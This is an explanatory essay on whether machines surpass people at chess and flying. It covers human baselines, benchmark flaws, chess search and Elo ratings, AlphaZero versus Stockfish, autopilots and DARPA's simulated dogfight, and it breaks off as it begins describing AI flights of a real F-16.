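# Machines that surpass people at chess, flying, driving, trading and recognition, as evidence of AI progress

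## What does it mean for a machine to surpass people at a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that people need intelligence to do. Since the 1990s such machines have matched or beaten people at several separate tasks: chess, some kinds of flying, driving in cities that engineers have mapped in advance, parts of financial trading, and recognising images, faces and speech. Many people argue from this record that machine intelligence is advancing, and that if it keeps advancing it may become general, able to do more or less whatever people can do with their minds.

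*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, says that general machine intelligence may come within reach of this generation, perhaps within a decade, as AI models solve more and more of the mental tasks that only people used to do. The report also allows that general machine intelligence may turn out to be a normal technology, with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

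A good deal in this argument hangs on the word "passed", which people use for quite different findings.

### Narrow and general

Most of the machines that surpass people at these tasks are narrow AI, meaning systems that engineers built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, adds that a narrow system cannot transfer what it has learned to other domains. A program that only plays chess is narrow, however well it plays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks people can.

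Beyond that rough meaning, definitions of AGI differ. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology for machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots already qualified because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability is not enough, and proposed rating every system on both how well and how widely it performs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also requires both, and criticizes the term as a constantly moving goalpost.

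Morris and colleagues classify a system's breadth as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. The objection seems right, because a model that writes essays, fixes software and describes photographs is plainly broader than a chess program, but that alone does not mean it can learn whatever a person can.

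Any claim about how broadly machines surpass people also depends on which tasks are counted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim usually picks the set. The historical record has the same weakness, because researchers chose its tasks rather than drawing them at random from everything people do. Some of those tasks suit machines unusually well. Board games, for example, have formal rules and a clear reward, as Canaan, Salge and colleagues observe in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019).

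### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" means better than some human baseline, which is the measured human performance a machine is compared with. Four baselines are in common use, and they represent very different levels of performance.

The lowest bar is the average person. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for AGI at the median human on most mental tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting what share of them the machine outperforms. How much such a result is worth depends on the task. Beating the average adult at recognising faces is an achievement because most adults do it all day, but beating the average adult at chess shows less because most adults play it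 badly.

For a task that takes training, the average expert is a more useful comparison. Morris and colleagues compare machines only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a machine's English prose against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They call a system at the 50th percentile of this group "competent", one at the 90th "expert", and one at the 99th "exceptional".

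They reserve the word "superhuman" for systems that outperform every human. In their table, they place the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish in that class and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, one class lower. They call these placings approximate, but the distinction is real because winning a single match against the best player does not establish a lasting lead over all players. The best individual is also an awkward statistical baseline because, as Burnell and colleagues note, it is difficult to put an error margin on the maximum of a sample. The top score rests on one person's performance, and a larger sample would probably have included a higher score.

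The last baseline is a group of people working together. For Genewein and colleagues, a "superintelligence" must beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify a date because people with better tools can do more, so a baseline without one would rise as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it. The "human" score on several language tests is also a group result, a majority vote among five workers.

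### Contests, tests and records of use

Evidence that a machine has passed any of these baselines comes from three kinds of comparison.

In a head-to-head contest, a machine and a person do the task against each other, as Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov did over six games. The human opponent is known by name, wants to win, and looks for weaknesses during play. But contests are short, so chance can affect the result. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, by four games to one. If two players were equally strong, a given one would still win at least four games out of five with probability 6/32, or almost one time in five. The result alone was therefore weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, and the case that machines surpass people at Go also rests on the stronger programs that followed. Contests also require a task with an opponent, or at least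 a common finishing line.

A fixed test, or benchmark, is a set of problems with a scoring rule. One example is SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English language tasks on which the best systems outscored people at six. Tests are easy to repeat, can contain thousands of items, and put many systems on one scale. The human score is often their weak point. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that on almost every SuperGLUE task, the systems had answered the full test and the people only part of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total. They scored 89.0%, and the five best systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six percentage points either way, so the machines' lead on that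 task could be due to chance.

Declerck and colleagues found other faults. Human workers on one of the tasks earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to read carefully. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the official answer, it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A system that has picked up accidental patterns in the training examples may get a point there that a careful reader loses.

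Even on a sound test, a score is an incomplete measure of ability. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that one can learn little about a system from a score of 80% without knowing how hard the questions were, and that two systems scoring 99% may differ greatly in ability if the test has no harder questions to separate them. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), François Chollet went further in 2019, arguing that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason.

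The remaining kind of evidence is an error rate in real use, such as crashes per million miles for driverless taxis and for human drivers. It is the most direct answer to the practical question, because it includes bad weather, careless users and situations no test designer thought of. Results in real use can differ greatly from results in tests. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as "expert" for the quality of its pictures, but thought it perhaps only "competent" in practice, since most users could not write the instructions needed to get its best pictures.

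Records of use are also hard to compare, because people and machines seldom face the same cases. A company decides where and when its machines operate, and may leave the hardest work to people. The result also depends on the choice of human baseline. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. This is a harder standard than a person in an old car. Rare failures also take a very long record to measure. If people make a fatal mistake once in a million uses, an equally dangerous machine would still have about a 90% chance of getting through its first hundred thousand uses without one.

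### Average and worst case

All three comparisons usually report an average, which can hide poor results in some cases. Burden treats a task as a set of instances, each with some probability of occurring. If p(μ) is the probability of an instance μ (such as one chess game against one opponent) and ψ(μ) is the machine's expected result on it, the average performance is the sum of p(μ) × ψ(μ) over all instances, and the worst-case performance is the lowest value of ψ(μ).

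A program's win rate depends on which strategies its opponents use. A game program might win 99.9% of games against ordinary play but lose every game against one peculiar strategy. If one opponent in a thousand uses that strategy, the program wins 99.8% of the time. If everybody learns to use it, the program loses every game, even though its code hasn't changed. Burden asks whether a hypothetical Deep Blue that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur would be good at chess.

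In April 2019, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a computer game for two teams of five, beat the world champion team. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. Canaan and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of its competitive games, but that one team of people beat it ten times in a row.

Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on the use. Average performance is enough for sorting holiday photographs. The worst case matters more when an opponent can look for weaknesses or when a single failure can kill someone, but it is much harder to establish because the number of cases to check multiplies with every feature that can vary. Six features with ten values each give a million combinations. People have worst cases too, such as when drivers fall asleep, so comparing a machine's strangest failure with a person's ordinary performance is as misleading as the reverse.

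### The same task or another one

A machine may also win at a slightly different task from the one people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players in private matches. The version that won could observe the whole visible map at once, while a human player sees one part at a time and has to move the camera. For a later public match, DeepMind made the program move a camera as well, and it lost to one of the same professionals. One game isn't enough to prove that the camera made the difference, but the earlier wins did come under easier conditions.

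The Dota 2 program had similar help. It received the health and attack strength of every unit in view as numbers, whereas a person would have to click on each unit in turn. Its developers also kept several altered rules in place until shortly before the later matches, and it never played with the game's full range of characters. Its reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook thought its players coordinated their moves in a way no human team could.

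The psychologist Chaz Firestone has proposed three steps for a fair comparison, which *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, and fit the task to whoever is doing it. He also separates performance from competence, a distinction that *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up. A poor result may come from how the tester set the task rather than from a missing ability. This distinction can count for the machines as well as against them, since incidental demands in a test can hide what a model can do.

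Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair contest between a person and a machine is possible, because the two differ in too many ways. Others think this kind of fairness doesn't matter. One defender of AlphaStar argued that its research was meant to help with complex real problems, so it is good for the program to exploit every advantage it has. Morris and colleagues also want to judge systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. That is surely right for someone who wants the job done, but it is less satisfactory for the argument from single tasks to general intelligence. A win that comes from faster reactions or a better view of the map is little evidence of how the machine would do at a task where those advantages are absent.

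### How the machines work

Four ideas recur in nearly all of these systems.

Search means choosing an action by working through possible futures. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and uses a formula to score how promising each position looks. It then works backwards, assuming that both sides choose their best moves. The number of lines grows very quickly with depth. In Go, a player has roughly 300 possible moves each turn, so looking six moves ahead means considering more than 700 trillion sequences. Practical programs therefore discard most lines early.

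A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers to produce other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The information about what a dog looks like is in the weights, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer.

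In supervised learning, a network trains on examples labeled with the right answers. For each example, the network produces an answer, and the training program measures how far it is from the right one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network usually does well on new examples that resemble the old ones. Somebody has to supply the answers, and the network also learns any mistakes in them.

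Reinforcement learning does without an answer for each step. The system tries actions, receives a reward signal such as a win or a loss, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The difficulty is to know which of many moves deserves the credit. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, had a neural network estimate the chances of winning from each position and corrected each estimate by the one that came after it. In its simplest form the rule is

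V(s) ← V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimate for the present position, V(s′) the estimate for the next, and α a small number that sets the size of the correction. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of V(s′), and over many games that information works its way back to the earlier moves. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and its last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

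AlphaGo combined all four ideas. Its neural networks learned first from human professionals' games and then from self-play, and they guided a search through possible moves. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat the earlier version. Self-play on that scale requires a perfect simulator, which the rules of a board game provide. Tesauro had already named robot control and financial trading as possible uses of his method, but warned that scarce data and the lack of a model to predict what happens next might limit its success there.

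## How did computers overtake the best chess players?

Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s mainly by searching through possible moves, using rules of thumb that people had written and very little learning. Neural networks took over about twenty years later, when machines were already well ahead. The difference matters for the wider argument because the early programs needed years of work by chess experts and could only play chess, while the later learning method also worked for Go.

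### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the resulting positions from White's side, so +1 means White is ahead by roughly the value of a pawn.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +1 |
| A | a2 | +4 |
| B | b1 | −2 |
| B | b2 | not examined |

Black wants a low score, so Black would answer A with a1, which gives White +1, and B with b1, which gives White −2. White should therefore play A. In this method, called minimax, the program takes the lowest score when Black is to move and the highest when White is to move.

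The program can skip b2 altogether. After finding b1 it knows that B is worth −2 at most, because Black can always choose b1. If b2 is even worse for White, B is worth less still. If b2 is better for White, Black won't play it. With x as the unknown score of b2, the value of White's position is

max(min(1, 4), min(−2, x)) = 1

for every possible x.

Alpha-beta pruning applies this test throughout the tree. The program tracks alpha, the highest score White can already force, and beta, the lowest score Black can force. When beta falls to alpha or below, the rest of that branch cannot change the decision. In the example, alpha is 1 when the program turns to B, and b1 lowers beta to −2. In a real game, b2 might lead to millions of positions, and the program would skip them all and still reach the same answer as a full minimax search to the same depth.

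How much work the program saves depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine all four positions. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, gives 30⁶ or 729 million final positions. If the program tried the best move first every time, it would have to examine only about 54,000 of them. Chess programmers have therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first.

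### Scoring an unfinished game

Chess programs score unfinished positions with a formula called the evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the formula in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop. It covered the value of the pieces, their freedom to move, the pawn structure, the safety of the king and many other features. The program multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results. An extra pawn might count +1.0, more active pieces +0.2 and an exposed king −0.5, for a total of +0.7. People chose the features and set the weights, partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning.

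Such a formula can give a badly wrong score in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a defended pawn, White seems to be a pawn up, although Black is about to take the queen. Stockfish therefore played out unresolved captures and checks before scoring the position.

It also took shortcuts that were less safe than alpha-beta. One of them, null-move pruning, assumes that passing would be worse than making a move. If a player would still have a winning position after giving the opponent a free turn, the program stops examining that line. The assumption fails in the rare positions where every legal move is worse than passing. Practical engines still use the shortcut, despite a few such mistakes, because the time saved lets them search other lines more deeply.

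### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½.

If A is rated 100 points higher, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.562, E is 1/1.562, or about 0.64, so A should score about 64 points in 100 games. If A is rated 800 points higher, the exponent is −2 and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player should then score about one point in 100 games, from either one win or two draws.

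The formula uses only the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would not change any prediction. This matters when comparing engines with people.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. IBM's team rebuilt the machine and tried again in May 1997.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips that the team had designed for chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Together the chips could in theory search about a billion per second, but dividing one search among so many chips wastes much of their work. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the machine's speed at 200 million positions per second and Kasparov's at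 two. The figure for Kasparov is rough, but a player who considers so few positions and still competes must be choosing them extremely well.

Deep Blue's team built its evaluation function by hand, wiring about 8,000 features into the chips. Hsu, who designed the chips, described speed as important but secondary. The team could have made the chips much faster but thought this too risky in the time left before the match.

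Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match and Deep Blue won the second. The next three were draws. Deep Blue then won the last game and took the match 3½ to 2½.

Six games, like AlphaGo's five, are too few to settle which player was stronger. If two equal players drew half their games, each would win a six-game match about 39% of the time. A player rated 100 points lower than the other would still win about one match in ten if draws were nearly as common. Kasparov outscored the machine 6½ to 5½ over the 1996 and 1997 matches combined, though he faced a different version each time. The 1997 match is therefore good evidence that a computer could play at the champion's level but weak evidence that it played better, though cheaper machines later provided stronger evidence.

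### From supercomputer to phone

Hsu estimated in 1999 that a new chip searching 30 million positions per second might be enough to beat the world champion from a desktop computer or even a laptop. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a personal computer without a special chip. It searched about eight million positions per second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ points out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. Its opponents were well short of world-championship standard, but it searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second. Faster processors can't explain that result, so it must be due mostly to better software.

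Stockfish's developers say that version 18, which was on rating lists by February 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and that it searches over 500 million positions per second on the fastest machines. Top players had stopped disputing Stockfish's superiority years earlier. In Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, a collection of grandmasters' reactions from 2017, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said he wouldn't even dream of winning one game against it.

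### Why the same approach failed at Go

This kind of program failed at Go partly because the game has so many possible moves, but the harder problem was evaluating positions. Counting pieces gives a crude but useful score in chess, whereas Go stones are identical and each one's value depends on other stones, sometimes on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, no scientist managed to write successful rules of thumb for the game. AlphaGo relied on learning instead. One neural network suggested which moves to examine, and another estimated who was winning, so the search could examine fewer moves and stop earlier. Lee Sedol said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until the second game of their 2016 match, when it played a 37th move that he called creative. People later found ways to beat strong Go programs,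 but AlphaGo's learned evaluation had overcome the problem that held back plain search.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind next asked whether one learning method could master several games. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested a program called AlphaZero on all three games. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

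AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position and estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows a line of moves, preferring moves that have a high probability, have led to good results so far, or have seldom been tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the program averages this estimate into the value of every move that led there. After many rounds, the program favours the move it has tried most often.

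Minimax passes back the single best or worst score, so one badly misjudged position can decide which move the program chooses. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of such a mistake.

The network starts with random weights, and the program plays games against itself. For each position it stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, π, and the eventual result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

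l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's choices, and the third penalises very large weights. The method can improve because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Training moves the network towards those choices, which makes the next search stronger.

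AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. It first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of chess training. But Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers that the phrase "4 hours of learning" was highly misleading, and he had a point, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs) were producing games during those hours. One chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

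AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program. That version of AlphaGo Zero had received less than a quarter of the training DeepMind eventually gave the program, so the result doesn't show that AlphaZero was stronger than the fully trained version.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. It was general in that the algorithm, network design and nearly all the settings were the same for the three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the one for chess couldn't play Go. All three games also have exact rules, two players and no hidden information. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that AI systems often failed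 when a task changed even slightly, and considered AlphaZero an important step towards solving that. AlphaZero showed that the same way of learning could work on a new game, which Deep Blue had not shown, but it still had to start from random weights for each one.

### The match with Stockfish, and the objections

DeepMind published two main matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish. The Elo gaps in this table come from inverting the formula, which gives a gap of 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)) for a score of S.

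| | Published in 2017 | Published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Equivalent Elo gap | 100 | 52 |

Romstad thought the first match meant little. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend more time on critical moves, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version of Stockfish used was a year old, ran with more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected many more draws under normal conditions.

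The second match dealt with most of this. The chess site chess24 reported that Stockfish now had the setup it used in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between programs, and could manage its own time. Romstad had correctly predicted more draws. Their share rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead shrank to about half, but it still won clearly. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a library of prepared opening moves, and it beat Stockfish with only a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

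The objection about hardware is harder to answer. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, complained that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on what would be his laptop. He exaggerated on both counts, since AlphaZero played on a single machine with four TPUs and Stockfish had far more than a laptop. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was designed for, and Stockfish couldn't have used TPUs. There is no neutral way to equate the two kinds of hardware, so we can't tell from the match exactly how much of AlphaZero's lead came from its method.

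AlphaZero and Stockfish used clearly different methods, with AlphaZero examining about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero's approach in public, provided an independent check on that approach by beating Stockfish in the final of the engine championship in 2019.

### How Stockfish took up a neural network

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers borrowed part of the idea, adding a small neural network to score positions but keeping the alpha-beta search, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A typical move changes only one or two pieces, so most of the network's first calculations stay valid, and the program updates only the rest. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Programmers first used the design in shogi.

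The network learned from millions of positions that a chess engine had already scored with a moderately deep search, so it could immediately estimate scores that the search took time to compute.

Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version of Stockfish searched only about half as fast as the old one. It still played better, because its better judgement of each position more than made up for the lost speed. In a test of 60,000 games against the old evaluation, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. That is a score of 63%, which works out to an advantage of about 93 Elo points, with an error margin of about two points.

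For a while users could choose between the network and the handwritten evaluation, which drew on decades of human chess knowledge. According to Stockfish documentation that a user copied to Lichess (2024), a chess site, the developers removed the handwritten one in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker. Later networks learned partly from Leela's evaluations. For version 19, released in 2026, Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, and they report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. The strongest chess program now combines a search descended from those of Deep Blue's era with an evaluation strongly influenced by AlphaZero's.

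### Are engine ratings comparable with human ones?

CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines, ranked Stockfish 17.1 first on its blitz list in May 2026, with a rating of 3792. The highest human rating is usually given as Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from May 2014. If both ratings were on the same scale, the 910-point gap would mean that Carlsen at his best could expect to draw about one game in 95 and win none.

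Elo ratings for people and chess engines aren't on the same scale. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, rates people from their games with each other, at events such as the Sinquefield Cup. The engines on CCRL's list play only other engines. Elo ratings measure differences between players on the same list, so without games between people and engines, ratings from the two lists can't be compared.

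Ratings can differ widely even between two lists of engines. CCRL (2025) rated the same Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, almost 300 points above its later blitz rating. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026), another testing site, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates other engines relative to it. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines can't be given realistic human ratings once they are superhuman.

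CCRL's blitz games are also much faster than those on FIDE's main list, allowing roughly two minutes per side plus a second per move, and they start from openings of up to 12 moves that the testers supply. About three-quarters of Stockfish's games on the blitz list were draws, and Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress the rating scale. Engines are clearly far ahead, but the gap of 910 points is only a rough indication of how far.

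### Does a person with an engine still add anything?

In 1998 Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the player's own strength. But the teams used different hardware and software, so the result doesn't show how much the people contributed and how much the computers did. The result also predates much stronger engines. Stockfish's developers estimate that their program gained at least 400 Elo points between 2016 and 2021 alone.

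A human partner can improve an engine's play only by overruling it with moves that are better on the whole. This requires positions that the person can recognise and the engine misjudges, and such positions did exist. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler said in 2018 that traditional engines could play aimlessly when a position had no solution to calculate. Vachier-Lagrave noticed that Stockfish had rated its position against AlphaZero as fine for about 20 moves while it was losing.

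Neural networks have probably closed most of that gap. One remaining example is the fortress, a setup in which the weaker side has fewer pieces but can't be broken down. A person can often see that the stronger side will never make progress, while an engine still rates that side as ahead because of its extra material. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, which suggests that people could still correct it there until quite recently. At normal playing speeds, a human partner who had to find these exceptions would now probably do more harm than good. People may be able to help more in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, but top-level games mostly end in draws, so any human contribution is hard to detect.

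People still have to decide how to use an engine's analysis. In 2017 Levon Aronian was preparing for games with a five-year-old program, because he wanted positions that suited his taste and that he would have to play himself. Fabiano Caruana thought that even a complete solution of chess wouldn't change the human game, since nobody could remember it.

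## Do machines fly better than human pilots?

Unlike a chess program, which always knows where every piece is, an aircraft's control system has to estimate its position from imperfect sensors while moving, and no programmer can write exact rules for how the air will behave. How well machines perform depends on the kind of flying. Autopilots have handled most of an airline flight for decades without machine learning. More recently, programs that use reinforcement learning have beaten an expert fighter pilot in a simulator and champion drone racers on short indoor tracks.

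### Airliners

An autopilot works as a feedback loop. It measures something, such as altitude, compares it with the value the pilot has set, and moves the controls to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times a second. A common version, the proportional-integral-derivative controller, calculates its command u from the error e, which is the set value minus the measured one:

u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

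Suppose the pilot sets 10,000 feet and the aircraft is at 9,900. The first term raises the nose in proportion to the 100-foot error. With that term alone, the aircraft would tend to overshoot 10,000 feet. The last term depends on how fast the error is changing, so it eases the nose down as the error shrinks. The middle term adds up past errors, which corrects for a steady disturbance such as sinking air. Engineers choose the three constants to suit the aircraft.

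Autopilots stack several of these loops. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe a simple stack they built for simulated F-16 fighters. An outer loop chooses where to go and how fast, a middle loop holds a set heading, altitude and speed, and an inner loop turns those settings into stick and throttle movements. On an airliner, the outer loop is a computer that follows the route the crew entered.

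Automatic landing works on the same principle. The airport transmits two radio beams, one along the centreline of the runway and one along a descent path of about three degrees, and the autopilot corrects any departure from them. Near the ground it uses a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height, and raises the nose to slow the descent before touchdown. An airliner first landed this way with passengers aboard in 1965. Airlines use automatic landing mainly in fog, when pilots may not see the runway in time to land by hand. Pilots do better in strong crosswinds, and the wind limits for automatic landing are usually stricter than those for manual landing.

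An autopilot also needs working sensors and an aircraft that responds normally. Without them, it typically disconnects and leaves the flying to the crew. In January 2009 a US Airways jet hit a flock of geese and lost thrust in both engines. Its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, a decision that an autopilot that follows a route and a radio beam cannot make. All 155 people aboard survived.

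Handing control from the autopilot to the pilots doesn't always work. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the crash killed all 228 people aboard. Airlines keep pilots aboard for the cases the autopilot can't handle, but a crew that has spent hours watching it may be poorly prepared to take over suddenly.

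Some emergencies are easier to automate because the aircraft still works. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, can choose an airport and land certain small aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated.

In airliners, machines are better than people at holding a course for hours and landing in thick fog. But nobody has shown that a machine alone would match a crew over a large number of whole flights, including emergencies. These systems also provide little evidence about machine learning. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) note in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that the autopilots in service follow fixed rules, which they attribute to a general lack of trust in AI.

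### A dogfight in a simulator

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether programs could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams competed in the final in August 2020. The winner was Falco, built by a small company, Heron Systems. Falco then faced an Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won all five fights, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that Banger never fired a shot.

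Falco had learned by trial and error. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the match, the program trained for about five weeks in billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other programs. The variety of opponents mattered because a program that practises against only one may learn only to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

The simulation gave the programs information that no real fighter has. According to Pope and colleagues, whose program for Lockheed Martin came second, each program received its own position, speed and orientation, along with its opponent's position, speed, orientation, rate of rotation and remaining health. The data had no sensor noise, and the simulation updated 50 times per simulated second.

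Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. The headset displayed the other aircraft's range, closing speed and relative altitude, and DeMay and colleagues, who ran the trials, intended it to match the information the programs received. But Banger had to read these values from a screen and judge from a picture how his opponent was turning, while Falco could calculate directly from the numbers. DeMay and colleagues call such perfect information unrealistic.

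Precise information was especially valuable because of how the simulation scored a hit. There were no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within about one degree of the line of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet, so it rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500. At 1,000 feet the zone was only about 35 feet across, not much more than an F-16's wingspan. Heron's developers trained Falco to steer smoothly, which helped it to keep an opponent inside that narrow cone.

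The simulation also spared Banger the g-forces of hard turns, which probably helped him. But it didn't enforce Air Force training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict head-on shots, and Banger said his habits made him reluctant to fly the way Falco did. Unlike Falco, he could learn during the match, and in the fifth fight he lasted longer by taking the combat down towards the minimum altitude, where earlier versions of Heron's program had often crashed.

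If Falco and the pilot had been equally good, Falco would have won all five fights only about 3% of the time. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. The programs were clearly better at this simulated task. Dan Javorsek, the project's manager, called the setting a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), and told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust simulation alone.

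### AI at the controls of a real F-16

AI agents next flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, which is an F-16 that engineers have modified so that a computer can fly it. Safety pilots aboard can switch the AI off. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), AI agents flew the aircraft 12 times in December 2022 against computer-simulated opponents.

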